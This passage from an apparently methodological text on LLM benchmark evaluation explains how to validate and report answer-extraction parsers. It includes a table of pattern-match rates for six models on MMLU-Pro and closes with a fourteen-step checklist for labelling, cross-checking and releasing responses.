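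Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, published another kind of evidence, the percentage of responses that each of their parser's patterns handled. They asked 13 models to answer multiple-choice questions by repeating the text of an option, then extracted the answer by trying four patterns in order: the text after "answer is", the text after "answer:", an option's wording, and the last sentence. A second program then picked the option closest in meaning to the extracted text. The table gives the percentages for six of the models on MMLU-Pro.

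| Model | After "answer is" | After "answer:" | Option's wording | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.75 | 1.92 | 8.24 | 17.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.75 | 2.73 | 3.74 | 9.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91.82 | 3.42 | 1.12 | 3.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 95.81 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 3.30 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 99.62 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 99.75 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

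The extraction rate is almost exactly 100% for every model, because nearly every response has a last sentence, so it doesn't show which models' responses are harder to parse. The breakdown shows that the two DeepSeek models' responses require the fallback patterns far more often than the other models' responses do. Nowak and colleagues read some of the DeepSeek responses and found that missing spaces were among the main reasons.

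The table can't show whether the parser read the answers correctly. If the last-sentence rule gave the wrong option 30% of the time, the parser would misread about 5% of the first DeepSeek model's responses and 0.04% of Nemotron-Cascade's. Labelling about a hundred of the DeepSeek responses that reached the last pattern would measure the actual error rate.

Nowak and colleagues also moved the correct option to each position in turn, to study whether models favour certain positions. The same test can expose a parser that reads the article "A" as a choice, since scores would rise whenever the correct option was A. But a model that prefers the first option would produce the same rise, so finding the cause would require reading the responses.

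### Letting others check a score

Readers can't assess a score unless they know exactly which parser produced it. The parser's name is rarely enough, because the score also depends on the version, the order of the patterns, how the parser cleans the text and what it does when no pattern matches. If a model judges the answers, readers also need its version and the prompt.

A written description of a parser can leave out important details. For mathematics questions, Hakim's appendix gives a pattern that matches a number after "answer is", "equals" or an equals sign, and then lists several strategies. Applied literally, the pattern would extract 1 from "the answer is 1,200". If the program takes the first match, it would also return an intermediate result from a response with several lines of working. Published code would show whether either error can occur.

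Evaluators should report extraction rates for every model and prompt, along with the share of responses that each pattern handled. When they read responses by hand, they can start with models that have unusually low extraction rates or often need the fallback. They should also state how they scored unreadable responses, since that choice can change how models rank.

Scoring the same responses with a second parser shows how much a result depends on the first, as Lyu's comparison of five extractors did. It takes little work because nobody has to run the models again. Where the two parsers disagree, at least one is wrong, so people can read those responses first.

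Agreement between parsers is weaker evidence, because they may share a mistake. For example, Nowak and colleagues adapted their patterns from MMLU-Pro's evaluation code, so comparing the two would probably miss errors common to both. Comparing parsers that work differently, such as a phrase list and an LLM judge, is a better test.

Validating a parser requires saved responses. Du and Hu could replace their word list without running the models again because they had kept the outputs. Other researchers can also apply newer parsers if they have the responses. A release should include the question identifier, the exact prompt, the full response, the parser's output, the final score and any human labels.

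Some evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Nowak and colleagues released the code that generates their diagnostic questions, but not a fixed set of questions, so that developers couldn't train models on them. An evaluator with private questions could still let an independent group rescore the responses.

### Checklist

1. Write the labelling rules, with examples of caveats, changes of mind and unfinished responses.
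2. Turn every known misreading into a test response, and run the tests after each change to the parser.
3. Sample real responses by model, prompt and parser result, and include those scored as correct.
4. Have two people label them without seeing the parser's output, the answer key or the model's name.
5. Report the labellers' raw agreement and kappa.
6. Use separate responses for repairing the parser and for measuring its errors.
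7. Weight the counts if the sample contains more of some groups than the full set of responses does.
8. Publish the table of counts for each model, with recall, specificity and their uncertainty.
9. Correct a measured rate only with error rates from the same model and prompt.
10. Name the parser and its version, and publish the code or the judge's prompt.
11. Report extraction rates and the treatment of unreadable responses.
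12. Score the same responses with a second parser, and read the disagreements.
13. Release the responses, or let an independent group rescore them.
14. Repeat the validation when the prompt changes or a new model joins the comparison.
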